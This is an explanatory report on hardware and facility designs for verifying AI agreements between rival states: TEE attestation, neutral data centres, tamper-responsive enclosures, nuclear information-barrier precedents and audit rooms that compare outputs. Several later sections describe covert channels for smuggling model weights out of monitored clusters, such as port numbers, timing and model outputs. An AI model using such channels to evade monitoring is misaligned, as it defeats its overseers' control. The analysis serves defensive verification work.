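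The Attestable Audits prototype was so slow because it had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues built it on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors, and tested it with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On the same number of processor cores, the model produced 1.84 tokens per second inside the enclave and 2.04 outside it, so the enclave reduced its speed by only 10 per cent.

The enclave also needed a larger machine, which raised the cost per 100,000 tokens from $2.61 to $5.80, or about 2.2 times. A GPU without a TEE produced the same number of tokens for 12 cents, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much. (The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the GPU's.) Schnabl and colleagues predicted that GPUs with TEEs might reduce the overhead to about 5 times, and the overhead in the newer Blackwell results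 is far lower than that.

### Proving where a model came from

A ministry that adjusts its model every week would keep producing fingerprints that aren't on the treaty's list. PAL*M offers a way around this by attesting to what someone did to a model as well as which model it is.

Suppose the ministry fine-tunes approved Model 17, training it a little further on its own logistics records. PAL*M runs the fine-tuning inside the TEE. It hashes the original model, the records and the new model, and the chips sign a statement that links the three hashes to the fine-tuning program. The rival can confirm that the new model was fine-tuned from Model 17 without seeing the model or the records.

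If the records don't fit in the TEE's memory, they stay on an ordinary disk, where the operator could alter them. PAL*M therefore hashes each record when the program reads it. Training programs read records in random order, so the system combines the hashes in a way that gives the same result in any order. Chantasantitam and colleagues report less than 11 per cent overhead for common operations, and they used an automated tool to confirm that their protocol has the intended security properties.

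PAL*M's analysis assumes that the chips work and leaves out side channels and physical attacks, such as swapping one GPU for another. PAL*M also can't show that a fine-tuned model is as safe as the original, and fine-tuning can disable a model's safeguards, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training*. A treaty would have to limit the kinds of fine-tuning allowed on an approved model, or require a new heavy check after each round of fine-tuning.

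### Keeping the keys

The design by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company, addresses the related problem of running a secret model on someone else's computers. The model's owner stores the weights encrypted, and a key server releases the key to an attested program in the TEE, much as the ministry releases the key for its plan.

The program only loads and runs a model, so it contains no secrets and every party can read its code. The same program can also serve many models. This would suit a plan check, because the rival could approve the program once and the ministry could then change models without a new review.

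The main difficulty is deciding where to put the key server. A cloud provider's built-in key service is convenient, but a thief who took over the owner's administrator account could change the rules and unlock the weights. The owner can avoid this by running the server on its own machines, but must then build the server securely and check attestation reports correctly. The server can also run inside the TEE, so the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite advice from RAND that effectively requires this option for models that the most capable states might try to steal.

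In a plan check, the ministry would probably keep the key on its own machine, since it already holds the plan. It could keep the key server offline except when a check is due, as the design also suggests.

The design covers two ways of including a GPU. The safer one uses a GPU with its own TEE. The other attaches an ordinary GPU to the processor's TEE and sends it unencrypted data, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic say "is not airtight". They don't cover the connections between GPUs.

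### Available parts, few finished products

AI companies have been slower than chip makers to offer confidential computing to customers. In *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, Ansari reviewed documents from May 2026 by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Google and Amazon rent out machines with TEEs, but neither lets customers of its main AI service get an attestation that a particular model answered them inside one. Anthropic and OpenAI don't document confidential inference, even though Anthropic co-wrote a design for it. Ansari concludes that the technology exists but the providers haven't decided to build the product.

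The double-blind test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which used OpenMined's software, came closer to what a plan check needs. But Schnabl and colleagues had criticised OpenMined's earlier work with TEEs because outsiders couldn't reproduce it, and the Gemini test only partly solved this problem.

Ansari's two papers appear to disagree about how ready the technology is. The April 2026 paper on hardware says TEEs for attesting AI work still need research and development. The September paper rates attested inference as "near-term", meaning the technology exists and needs perhaps two or three years of integration.

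The two ratings mostly measure different things. In April, Ansari asked whether TEEs on AI chips were good enough for governance, including against determined attackers. In September, Ansari asked whether the mechanism had a commercial basis, and assessed its resistance to attack separately. The April paper itself rates a related use of attestation "near-term" if it builds on commercial TEEs, but says that resisting a state needs more research.

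The April rating also relied on an older source's claim that confidential computing didn't work across several GPUs. NVIDIA's newer products remove that objection for a single server, but the paper's other objections remain, such as side channels and the difficulty of replacing encryption methods built into hardware. Both papers are pessimistic about the ministry's case. The September paper finds none of its 20 mechanisms adequate when a highly capable state runs the model.

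### A chip maker under one state's law

Gloria Z warns that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could produce a valid report for any software without having the chip. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American companies, so if the US government ordered one of them to certify a key for an American ministry, the ministry could sign its own verdicts. An American rival could obtain the plan the same way. Using an Intel processor with an NVIDIA GPU wouldn't help, because the same government has power over both companies.

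One reply is that the authority to approve a machine could move to a party that both states choose. The two states already decide which checking program is acceptable, but the chip makers decide which chips count as genuine. Gloria Z suggests spreading this trust by involving more keys, but gives no detailed design. For instance, an international agency might issue a second certificate for each chip used in plan checks, and both states would reject any report without it. A forged certificate from NVIDIA would then not be enough to get a report accepted.

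Confidential computing wouldn't necessarily require new chips, and a plan check needs only a few machines, so the agency could certify them one by one. But NVIDIA puts the private key into each chip, and the agency couldn't be sure the company hadn't kept a copy. One possible solution is to derive each chip's key from tiny random physical differences between chips, which would tie the chip's identity to its hardware. According to Ansari's hardware paper, this needs more research.

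The same paper describes more ambitious proposals, in which a chip would need permission from all or most of a group of governments before doing certain work. Nobody has built a prototype. The governments would also have to agree on who gets a vote and what happens if one of them doesn't answer.

Even a perfect system of shared certificates would leave the chip maker in control of the design. A certificate can show that a chip is the one the agency examined, but not that NVIDIA did not build in a backdoor. Open designs for a chip's security components, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, would let both states read the plans, and some commercial products already use such designs. The states would still need to know that the factory had followed the plans, which is one reason to want hardware that both sides have inspected.

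## The case for hardware that both sides inspect in a neutral facility

Anyone left alone with a machine can try to extract its attestation key. Supporters of joint inspection conclude that attestation is only as trustworthy as the machine's physical custody. They argue that the two states should choose and inspect the machine together, and that neither should ever be left alone with it.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that NVIDIA doesn't claim its confidential computing withstands sophisticated physical tampering. They think software in TEEs may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major attack on its own machines, but they doubt it would hold against a sophisticated attacker with unrestricted access. According to a talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025), an attacker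 who has a chip for long enough can image it, copy its design and read its secrets while it runs. Guards and cameras prevent an attacker from having that much time with the chip.

Joint custody of every AI chip a country owns would be expensive, but checking a plan takes only a few machines. Two states could keep these in a single room and watch them far more closely than they could watch a whole industry. They would still use attestation to confirm which program each machine had loaded.

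### The neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues propose a data centre run by a neutral institution, which could be a third state or an international body. The Prover and the Verifier both inspect and monitor the building, and in normal operation nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. Ideally, the host country is not strongly aligned with either party.

Suppose the ministry and its rival put their plan-check machine in such a building. Before the first check, engineers from both countries confirm that the building matches its drawings, the machines are the approved ones, and every cable has a known purpose. They then seal the machines and switch on the sensors. Inspectors return when a part needs replacing or one side demands a challenge inspection, and sometimes at random.

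The sensors could include ordinary and infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers. They should detect someone opening a rack without picking up what the chips are computing, so their readings can't be too detailed. For example, measuring a GPU's power use 1,000 times a second can reveal data even in confidential mode, while totals over longer periods don't carry the same risk. The machines could also answer a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, so that disconnecting one would leave a gap in the record. A gap wouldn't prove tampering, because AI chips often fail on their own.

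Harack and colleagues describe several ways to control the data that crosses the building's boundary.

| Design | How data gets in and out | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air gap (no outside connection) | Couriers bring encrypted files and, separately, the keys | Blocking every radio signal, sound and human leak |
| Monitored network | Trusted equipment makes a commitment to everything that crosses the boundary | Someone could hide data in apparent noise, such as the last digits of a timestamp |
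| Double encryption | A gateway encrypts outgoing data with one key from each side, so neither can read it alone | Both sides have to trust the gateway |

A building can also combine the monitored network with double encryption. Any of these designs can easily handle a plan check, because only a short signed verdict has to leave the facility. For a one-bit answer, Harack and colleagues mention raising a flag visible from far outside. But a flag can't carry a digital signature, so both sides would have to trust whoever raised it.

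Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every device in the building that can store data, without asking the other. Little would be lost in a plan check, because the ministry has its own copy of the plan and the rival has its own copy of the tests. But a side that expected an unwelcome verdict could wipe the machine first, so the other would have to count these wipes, as it would any missing verdict.

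Nobody has announced such a facility. In 2025 Harack and colleagues thought construction could plausibly start immediately, but said the facility's main security problems had no publicly known robust solution. They describe the possibility that neutral data centres will prove infeasible as a major crux for AI verification.

### Location, repairs and a way out

Putting the facility in a neutral country removes the advantage that either rival would have on its own soil. But the host still controls which people and equipment can reach the site, can listen for signals coming out of it, and can seize it by force. The two states could guard the building themselves, as they do their embassies, but their guards could not hold off the host's army. Harack and colleagues suggest several facilities in different countries, so that no host can extract concessions by threatening to close the only one.

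Other countries' spies would be interested in the facility too. The AI data centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. A facility that regularly received military secrets from two great powers would be an even more attractive target.

If someone seized the building, wiping the machines would protect the secrets, provided the command arrived in time. Between checks, the only secrets on the machines would be the chips' own keys. The attacker would still have the hardware, and could study it for weaknesses shared by identical machines elsewhere.

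Harack and colleagues also imagine large neutral data centres that train and run models. A state that left the agreement would lose the computing power it had placed there, which gives it a reason to stay. If the ministry left an agreement that provided only a small facility for checking plans, it would lose only the facility's verdicts, so such an agreement would be easier to sign but also easier to abandon.

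Repairs are a more ordinary problem, but they would come up much more often. For each one, a technician has to open a machine that both sides have sealed and install new parts. Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to reopen a sealed enclosure. They suggest installing more chips than the work requires and leaving failed ones in place, much as a solid-state drive works around worn-out memory. For a plan check, the states could scrap the machine and unseal another from a batch they had already inspected.

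It is less clear how to watch a building that has no connection to the outside. If the cameras send pictures to the rival's capital, hidden code could try to leak data through them, for instance by making a status light blink in a pattern. If the cameras send nothing, each side has to rely on guards inside and needs a way to know that nobody has interfered with the guards or the cameras. Harack and colleagues raise this problem without solving it, though they note that the two sides can avoid it in a connected building by fixing in advance what information may leave. One compromise would be a very slow one-way link that carries only a few coarse sensor readings.

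### RAND's secure inference data centres

One-way links are already part of the design in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which describes purpose-built facilities that run trained models while protecting them from the most advanced state attackers. The design divides the computer system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design meets its specification, for the most critical components and the protocols that connect the parts. Each component would have only the features it needs, because attackers could target any extra ones.

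The target is Security Level 5, the highest of five levels RAND had earlier defined for protecting AI models. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, explains that the top two levels are meant to defend against highly sophisticated attackers, including states.

RAND says that such facilities "can be built today with proven technologies". This is much more optimistic than what Harack and colleagues wrote a year earlier, but the two judgments are closer than they look because proven parts don't guarantee a secure building. RAND recommends detailed design work and prototypes next, so there is not yet a finished facility that has survived a serious attack, which would be the strongest evidence.

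RAND also warns that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would make the facilities unsuitable for many purposes, but these restrictions suit a plan check. The bigger problem is that the design protects models from outside attackers, while a plan check must also protect each party from the other. The two states would have to add joint inspection, shared control of the doors and a way for both to approve the software.

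### Putting the guard around the chip

Another group of proposals would protect the chip itself, so that the building matters less. *Interim Report* by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) set out a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. It works like this:

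1. A tamper-resistant enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor.
2. Data going to or from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can read, block or encrypt it.
3. The guarantee processor tests the data against an agreed rule and signs a certificate that gives only the result.
4. If sensors detect a break-in, a separate circuit wipes the keys and other secrets. It can also destroy the AI chip, for instance by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.
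5. The rules change only when enough of the parties named in advance have signed the update.

Two rival states could inspect only the guarantee processor and treat the AI chip as a black box, since the AI chip is too complex to check for hidden changes. The guarantee processor can be small and its design can be public, so each state could compare the design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different makers and accepting the majority result, although this gives a saboteur three chips to target.

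The enclosure detects a break-in with a conductor that runs back and forth through its walls. A circuit constantly measures the conductor's electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it, and a battery keeps the circuit running when the power is off.

Some enclosures are only tamper-evident, meaning that inspectors can tell afterwards if someone has opened them. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for many kinds of verification. In a plan check it would be enough for the rival, which could throw out any verdict from a damaged machine, but not for the ministry, because the thief would have read the plan by the time anyone noticed the damage. The ministry needs an enclosure that destroys the secrets inside as soon as a break-in begins.

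Heat is the main engineering problem. A leading AI chip gives off as much as 1,200 watts, and an enclosure that keeps drills out also tends to keep heat in. The 2024 report works through the simplest solution, a solid copper wall 2 centimetres thick pressed against a 700-watt chip with an area of 820 square millimetres. The temperature difference across the wall is the heat per unit of area, times the thickness, divided by copper's conductivity:

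(700 ÷ 0.00082) × 0.02 ÷ 401 ≈ 42°C

If the outside of the wall were at 20°C, the chip would run at about 62°C, which is acceptable. Other options include liquid cooling, with a heat exchanger in the wall, and metal foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool.

A plan check that needs little computation would avoid the heat problem. For decades, companies have sold small security processors in enclosures that erase their keys when someone breaks in. Banks and governments use them to guard encryption keys. As of April 2025, four such devices, from IBM and a firm called Private Machines, had the top rating under the American government's standard. One of them might be powerful enough to run the ministry's four comparisons. But neither company publishes much about how its protections work, partly because secrecy makes the devices harder to attack. A rival state would therefore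 be reluctant to accept one.

In 2024 Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether state attackers could break the best enclosures. By April 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought that such attackers probably could, though the cost per device was unknown. This is a reason to put the enclosure in a guarded building, where it only has to hold until someone notices the attack, rather than leave a sealed machine in the ministry's own basement. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne similarly proposes linking the attestations of a data centre's components to tamper-evident cameras and access logs that outsiders can check.

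FlexHEGs are still mostly at the design stage. The 2024 report mentions work on a proof of concept, made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, that wasn't meant to meet all the security requirements. The 2025 reports also mention a prototype that takes detailed power measurements. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the mechanism into new AI chips and replacing the old chips in leading-edge work would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. They also consider adding it to existing chips, for example by replacing the card that connects them to the network. Modifying existing chips would be enough for a handful of plan-check machines.

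### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

Rival states have opened very sensitive sites to each other before. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe these inspections in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis of 33 arms control treaties. They found that the parties to two-state treaties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases, and that treaties with many members were about ten times as likely as two-state treaties to use an institution's inspectors. These findings suggest that two rivals would be more likely to guard a plan-check machine themselves than to hand it to a neutral body.

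The closest precedent for a plan check is the Trilateral Initiative, in which Russia and the United States tried to prove something about nuclear weapon material without revealing its secrets. The two countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) launched it in Vienna on 17 September 1996 (Nicholas, 2023, *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative*). They wanted to place plutonium from dismantled weapons under permanent international monitoring. Much of the plutonium was still in classified shapes, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons forbids nuclear states to help others build them, so the inspectors had to be kept from learning how the weapons worked.

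Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, describes the choices in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The parties could have accepted only unclassified material, which would have been easy, or verified that each object was a warhead, which would have exposed far more. They chose to accept classified objects without trying to establish that they came from a warhead. The experts then looked for a measurement that could not reveal anything secret, but didn't find one. So they chose to take sensitive measurements and hide them behind an "information barrier", which lets out only a pass or a fail.

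The parties decided to check whether the container holds plutonium, whether that plutonium is weapons-grade, with at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, and whether there is more of it than an agreed minimum. These tests compare hidden values with thresholds, as the ministry's four rules do.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA together designed an instrument called the AVNG. The United States paid for it and the Russian institute VNIIEF built it, according to Smith's *AVNG*, an annotated bibliography. *AVNG System Objectives and Concept*, by Razinkov, Livke and colleagues, a joint Russian and American team, explains how it worked. One detector measured the energies of gamma rays from a container to identify which kinds of plutonium were present. Another counted neutrons, and the two results together gave the plutonium's mass. Computers inside a shielded enclosure compared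 the measurements with the thresholds, and a panel outside showed a green or red light for each question. The instrument had no memory that survived a loss of power, and it erased its working memory after every session or if anything unexpected happened, such as a fire.

This protected the host, but the inspectors also needed some assurance that the lights reflected the actual measurements. The AVNG therefore had an open mode, which displayed all the measurements for unclassified plutonium of known mass and composition. It switched to this mode only when it detected a container with special grooves that could not be mistaken for wear. However, a rigged instrument could also detect the grooves and give accurate results only when they were present.

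An American demonstration at Los Alamos in August 2000 had partly dealt with this problem. The hosts measured two unclassified plutonium samples in the open mode of a similar instrument. They switched to the secure mode and measured a real nuclear weapon component in front of a Russian delegation. Afterwards the Russians picked one of the two known samples, and the hosts measured it again in secure mode to show that the lights gave the right answers. The rival could test a plan-check machine the same way, by mixing in made-up plans that the machine couldn't distinguish from real ones.

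The three parties formally accepted pass-or-fail measurements as the basis for verification, although these gave the IAEA far less information than it normally gets. They informally used 1 per cent of the monitored stock as the smallest diversion worth worrying about, which determined how many containers to sample. They had largely settled the arrangements for the first two storage sites, Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. The final report in 2002 found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from starting.

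The project stopped for political reasons. The United States wanted to submit whole plutonium cores, while Russia preferred to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first. A separate plutonium disposal deal in 2000 drew attention away from the project. By November 2001 the two countries were close to a model agreement, but the Bush and Putin administrations had little interest in it. Shea later wrote that they chose to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". Rockwood and Shea argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement could still serve as the basis for a new one.

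Russia finished the AVNG anyway and demonstrated it to a joint audience in Sarov in June 2009, seven years after the project ended. The demonstration used both modes and several multi-kilogram plutonium sources, according to *AVNG system demonstration*, but the plutonium was reference material made for the purpose. Britain and Norway built a simpler information barrier in the same period. They tested it on cobalt-60 because using weapon material might have spread weapon secrets, according to a UK government account of its verification programme. None of these instruments has verified a weapon under a treaty.

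The comparison with AI has limits, because plutonium doesn't change. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect that inspection rules for AI would need constant revision, since AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Constant revision would affect heavy checks much more than light ones.

The Trilateral Initiative also left open how an inspector can know that nobody has rigged the instrument, which is a problem for any jointly inspected machine. If the IAEA built the instrument, the host state might need 18 months to examine it before allowing it near a weapon. The experts preferred to have the host build several copies. The IAEA would take one away to examine and keep the rest under seal.

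The two states could do the same with plan-check machines. Suppose the ministry supplies 20, and the rival picks 5 at random to take apart and 1 of the remaining 15 to use. If the ministry has rigged 3 of them, there is a 40 per cent chance that the rival takes none of those apart, and then a 1 in 5 chance that it picks a rigged machine to use. The rigging therefore succeeds about 8 per cent of the time, and rigging more or fewer machines doesn't improve the ministry's odds. This assumes that the rival would recognise a rigged machine when it took one apart. It probably would if the machine used a simple chip of an old design, but if the machines used advanced AI chips, it might take apart all 20 and still miss the rigging.

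## The case for doing without a shared trusted processor

The two states might do better not to share a chip if a rival could take apart 20 advanced chips and still miss the tampering. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system without a shared chip. Each state brings a computer that it trusts but its rival doesn't. The computers do the same calculation, and nothing leaves the room unless their answers match. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Cankaya published it partly to find out what is wrong with it.

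### Why no complex chip will satisfy both sides

A hardware Trojan is a hidden change made to a chip to weaken or control it. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the American standards agency NIST, places the risk of Trojans mainly in the early stages of design and manufacture. Guards and cameras offer little protection, because the chip may already contain a Trojan when it arrives.

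Cankaya cites a Trojan that researchers made by changing only a chip's dopants, the impurities that give each part of the chip its electrical properties. They added no circuitry and left the layout unchanged, and Cankaya considers such a change nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Photographing a simple old chip and comparing it with its design might therefore miss this kind of Trojan.

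In their survey, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture is enough. The attacks they cover include malicious circuit designs from outside suppliers, altered dopants and swapping the silicon inside the package for a different piece. Cankaya and colleagues add that no software update can repair any of these once the chip is in use.

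Cankaya writes that researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Even a perfect processor would need other chips around it. To read data from an optical fibre, a machine needs a transceiver with its own complicated signal processor, and securing the supply chain for such parts takes years even when only one state has to trust them.

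Ilhan and colleagues draw a milder conclusion from the same evidence. They want several defences at once, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips, and they want neutral bodies to do the checking. A plan-check machine would belong in the strictest group, and it needs few chips. Their survey is therefore a good reason to distrust any single test, but a weaker reason to give up on shared chips. Cankaya does recommend largely giving up on them, at least for general-purpose processors and AI chips, partly because Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months using parts already on sale. Nobody could build a trusted supply chain that quickly.

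### Comparing answers through glass

Under Cankaya's strict rule, a state trusts only hardware made and assembled at home, and software that it wrote itself or can verify mathematically. Everything else that processes data stays untrusted, even after an inspection. Few states make their own advanced chips, so many would have to borrow a computer from an ally or use a simple one.

Suppose some of the ministry's secret data has to pass through the rival's computer. The ministry's fear is that the computer will send out more than the agreed answer. The design deals with this as follows:

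1. The ministry's computer and the rival's computer receive the same data and do the same calculation.
2. The rival's computer sends its answer down an optical fibre. A splitter in the fibre gives the ministry a copy of everything sent.
3. The ministry compares this copy with its own answer. If a single bit differs, the answer goes no further.
4. If the answers match, a device belonging to the ministry turns the light into an electrical signal and then into new light. This removes anything hidden in the original light, such as tiny changes of wavelength. The device also chooses when to send, so that delays can't carry a message.
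5. The rival now has to worry that the ministry's device changed the answer. A second splitter sends a copy of the new light back to the rival's computer, which compares it with what it sent.

Both sides have to trust the splitters, but these are very simple. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused so that light divides between them. It contains no logic, and an inspector can examine it with a microscope.

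One-way links are nearly as simple. An optical isolator lets light through in only one direction. For extra safety, the sending end has no detector and the receiving end has no laser. Splitters on both sides of the isolator let the ministry watch for light travelling the wrong way. If either state wants to examine one of these parts more closely, inspectors can replace it at short notice and take the original to a laboratory.

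Comparing the outputs of several computers is an old technique that aircraft, trains and spacecraft rely on, mostly to catch accidental faults. There is less evidence that it stops attackers. One research design that Cankaya cites depends on physically different processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on a single chip. Another, TrustGuard, puts a small checking device between an untrusted computer and the outside world. The device repeats the computer's arithmetic and blocks any output that doesn't follow from it. Its prototype needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough that mathematical verification looks feasible.

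The method fails if all the computers have the same flaw, so they should come from different suppliers and share little code. Yet their answers must match exactly, which is easy for the ministry's four light checks but harder for a heavy check, which runs a language model. Different chips can produce slightly different results because computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters. On a machine that keeps 16 digits, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 can give 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Such differences occasionally change a word in a language model's output.

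Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that popular inference programs give repeatable answers if someone records the right details. These include the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips divide the work and how many requests they process together. With this information, a different kind of computer can imitate the original rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion weights, though the program is a proof of concept and isn't built for speed.

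A state without fast chips of its own could still take part in a check that needs a lot of computation. Its small trusted computer would send the work to an ordinary GPU that the state doesn't trust, then compare the GPU's result with the other side's. The GPU would never receive the other side's result, so it couldn't copy it.

### Three computers in the ministry's building

Cankaya designed the system to audit what AI chips have already done, and the paper doesn't describe approving a plan in advance. Applying it to the ministry's plan is an extrapolation, though most of the steps carry over easily.

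The audit room would be inside the ministry's data centre. It would hold at least three computers, supplied by the ministry, the rival and a third state. All three, including the rival's, would read the plaintext plan, but the rival's computer would connect to the outside only through the splitters and the ministry's converter. The plan would never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

A check might then run like this:

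1. The states agree on the rules, the lists and the exact format of the answer. Each writes its own checking program for its own computer, so no chip has to attest that it loaded a shared one.
2. The ministry sends the rival its commitment C, as in the simplest version of the plan check.
3. The rival sends C and a fresh nonce into the room over a one-way link. A splitter delivers them to all three computers.
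4. The ministry feeds in the plan P and the random string r, again through a splitter, so that every computer gets the same data.
5. Each computer recomputes the commitment, tests the four rules and writes out C, the hash of the rules R, the nonce and a verdict.
6. If all three answers match, the ministry's converter sends the answer out, and both sides receive a copy. If they don't match, nothing leaves and the states investigate.

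The ministry can stop the rival's computer from adding anything to the message, including a hidden secret, because it knows the whole message in advance. It already has C, R and the nonce, and it can work out the verdict itself.

The rival, in turn, worries that the ministry, which controls the cable, could send a false verdict down it. Cankaya leaves open how to secure this link. The rival's computer could sign its answer, but the ministry can't predict a signature made with someone else's private key, and many signature schemes use random numbers, which could carry pieces of the plan. The states would need a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, so that the ministry could use the public key to confirm that the signature contained nothing extra.

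| Part | Who trusts it | How the other side protects itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ministry's computer | The ministry | The rival accepts a verdict only if its own computer agrees |
| The rival's computer | The rival | The ministry isolates it and checks every bit it sends |
| The third state's computer | The third state | Its answer can't replace either of the others, but may help show which one is wrong |
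| The ministry's converter | The ministry | The rival's computer sees a copy of what the converter sends |
| Splitters and one-way links | Both | Either side can take one away to examine |
| The walls and sensors | Both | Both sides inspect them |

When several TEEs from different makers check the plan, one broken chip is enough to leak it. The audit room avoids this weakness because secrecy depends on the room itself, so the ministry can assume from the start that the rival's computer is hostile.

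The room therefore has to leak extremely little information. Cankaya thinks defenders can limit hidden signals to less than a few kilobits per second much more easily than they can eliminate them. That may be enough to protect a large model, because at 1 kilobit per second a thief would need about 250 years to extract a trillion one-byte weights. But the ministry's plan is one of only about 40 million possibilities, so the rival needs just 26 bits to identify it, which the same leak would reveal in a fraction of a second.

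Cankaya recognises this problem and notes that even a few leaked bits can matter in an audit room. The room is small, perhaps three server racks, so the ministry can shield it much more thoroughly than a whole data centre. It could be even smaller for a light check. Power lines are among the most serious routes for hidden signals, but three simple computers could probably run on batteries instead.

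Disagreements between the computers can also leak information. The rival could program its computer to give a wrong answer whenever the hall number is even, and would learn one bit from whether a verdict arrived. With 2,000 combinations of model and hall, about 11 such checks of the same plan would identify both the model and the hall. Cankaya proposes that the states agree on a maximum fault rate and investigate if it is exceeded. The ministry would want that maximum to be very low.

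Finally, the ministry would have to destroy the computers that have read the plan, or keep them in the room and wipe their memory in a way it could verify.

### Hashing everything that leaves a cluster

A plan check in such a room would still examine a document. Two works presented in 2026 at ICML, a large machine learning conference, apply similar methods to the machines that would later run the model.

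The first is a gateway that would make a commitment to all the data entering and leaving an AI data centre. Cankaya and colleagues place it after the data centre decrypts incoming traffic and before that traffic reaches the AI chips. The gateway first removes places where a sender could hide information. For example, every network connection uses a port number, and a sender with 28,232 to choose from can hide about 15 bits in the choice, so the gateway replaces such numbers with random ones.

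Neither state can be allowed to choose the random numbers, since it could hide a message in them too. Each side's device therefore commits to a number, both devices then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two. If either number is random, so is the result. The gateway also holds traffic and releases it on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in the traffic's timing.

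It then hashes the contents of the traffic and sends the rival only the hashes. A splitter lets the ministry confirm that nothing else is going out. The rival can later pick a hash and require the ministry to take the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

A model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens, so someone could guess very short messages. The random string r prevents this kind of guessing in a plan check. For messages, Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least 10 tokens in each one or hashing many together.

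The ministry would have to store all the traffic behind the hashes. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, the worst-case estimate is 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives to hold that would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

The largest remaining hiding place is the model's own answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who controls an inference server and hides the model's weights in its output. Using their results, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still get through when a checker reruns the model and compares the answers. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, this comes to

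200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

which is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day. The gateway's value thus depends heavily on whether checkers can rerun models exactly, as Cankaya hopes.

As of the 2026 paper, the gateway existed as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries about 2,500 times as much, 100 gigabits per second. Other engineers have built devices that clean up traffic at 100 gigabits per second, but without the safeguards needed when two states distrust each other. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system that combines network taps with recomputation, according to its *AI Verification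 is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

The gateway is meant only to stop the results of secret computing from leaving the data centre. It doesn't determine whether the traffic obeys any rules, limit secret messages coming in, or directly prevent the secret computing itself.

### Limiting the output that nobody can explain

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) starts from the same worry but quantifies it. A device belonging to the Verifier isolates the Prover's machines and records commitments to their encrypted traffic. The Verifier occasionally picks an output at random, and the Prover must show that a computation that follows the rules would have predicted it well from the recorded inputs.

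The reasoning comes from information theory. If a permitted computation gives a token the probability p, then the token carries

−log₂ p

bits that the computation doesn't explain. A token predicted with 99 per cent probability leaves about 0.015 bits unexplained, and one predicted with 50 per cent leaves a full bit. If a checker can't predict the token at all and the vocabulary has 200,000 entries, the figure is nearly 18 bits. A low total means that the ministry has little room to send out the results of secret work. Perfect reruns aren't necessary, although better predictions give a tighter limit.

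The work describes three ways to do the recomputation without exposing the ministry's data. The ministry's computer can do it inside an enclosure that the rival controls, or the rival's computer can do it inside one that the ministry controls. The third way is a zero-knowledge proof. The audit room mostly resembles the second, since the rival's computer reads the secret and the ministry controls the exits.

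This scheme covers what leaves the monitored machines, which helps show that they aren't doing useful secret work. It includes an analysis of possible attacks, but only a rough plan for a prototype. Neither ICML work has tested its protections on a real cluster against a determined attacker, and both depend on data having no other way out.

### Guards, shared parts and hidden sites

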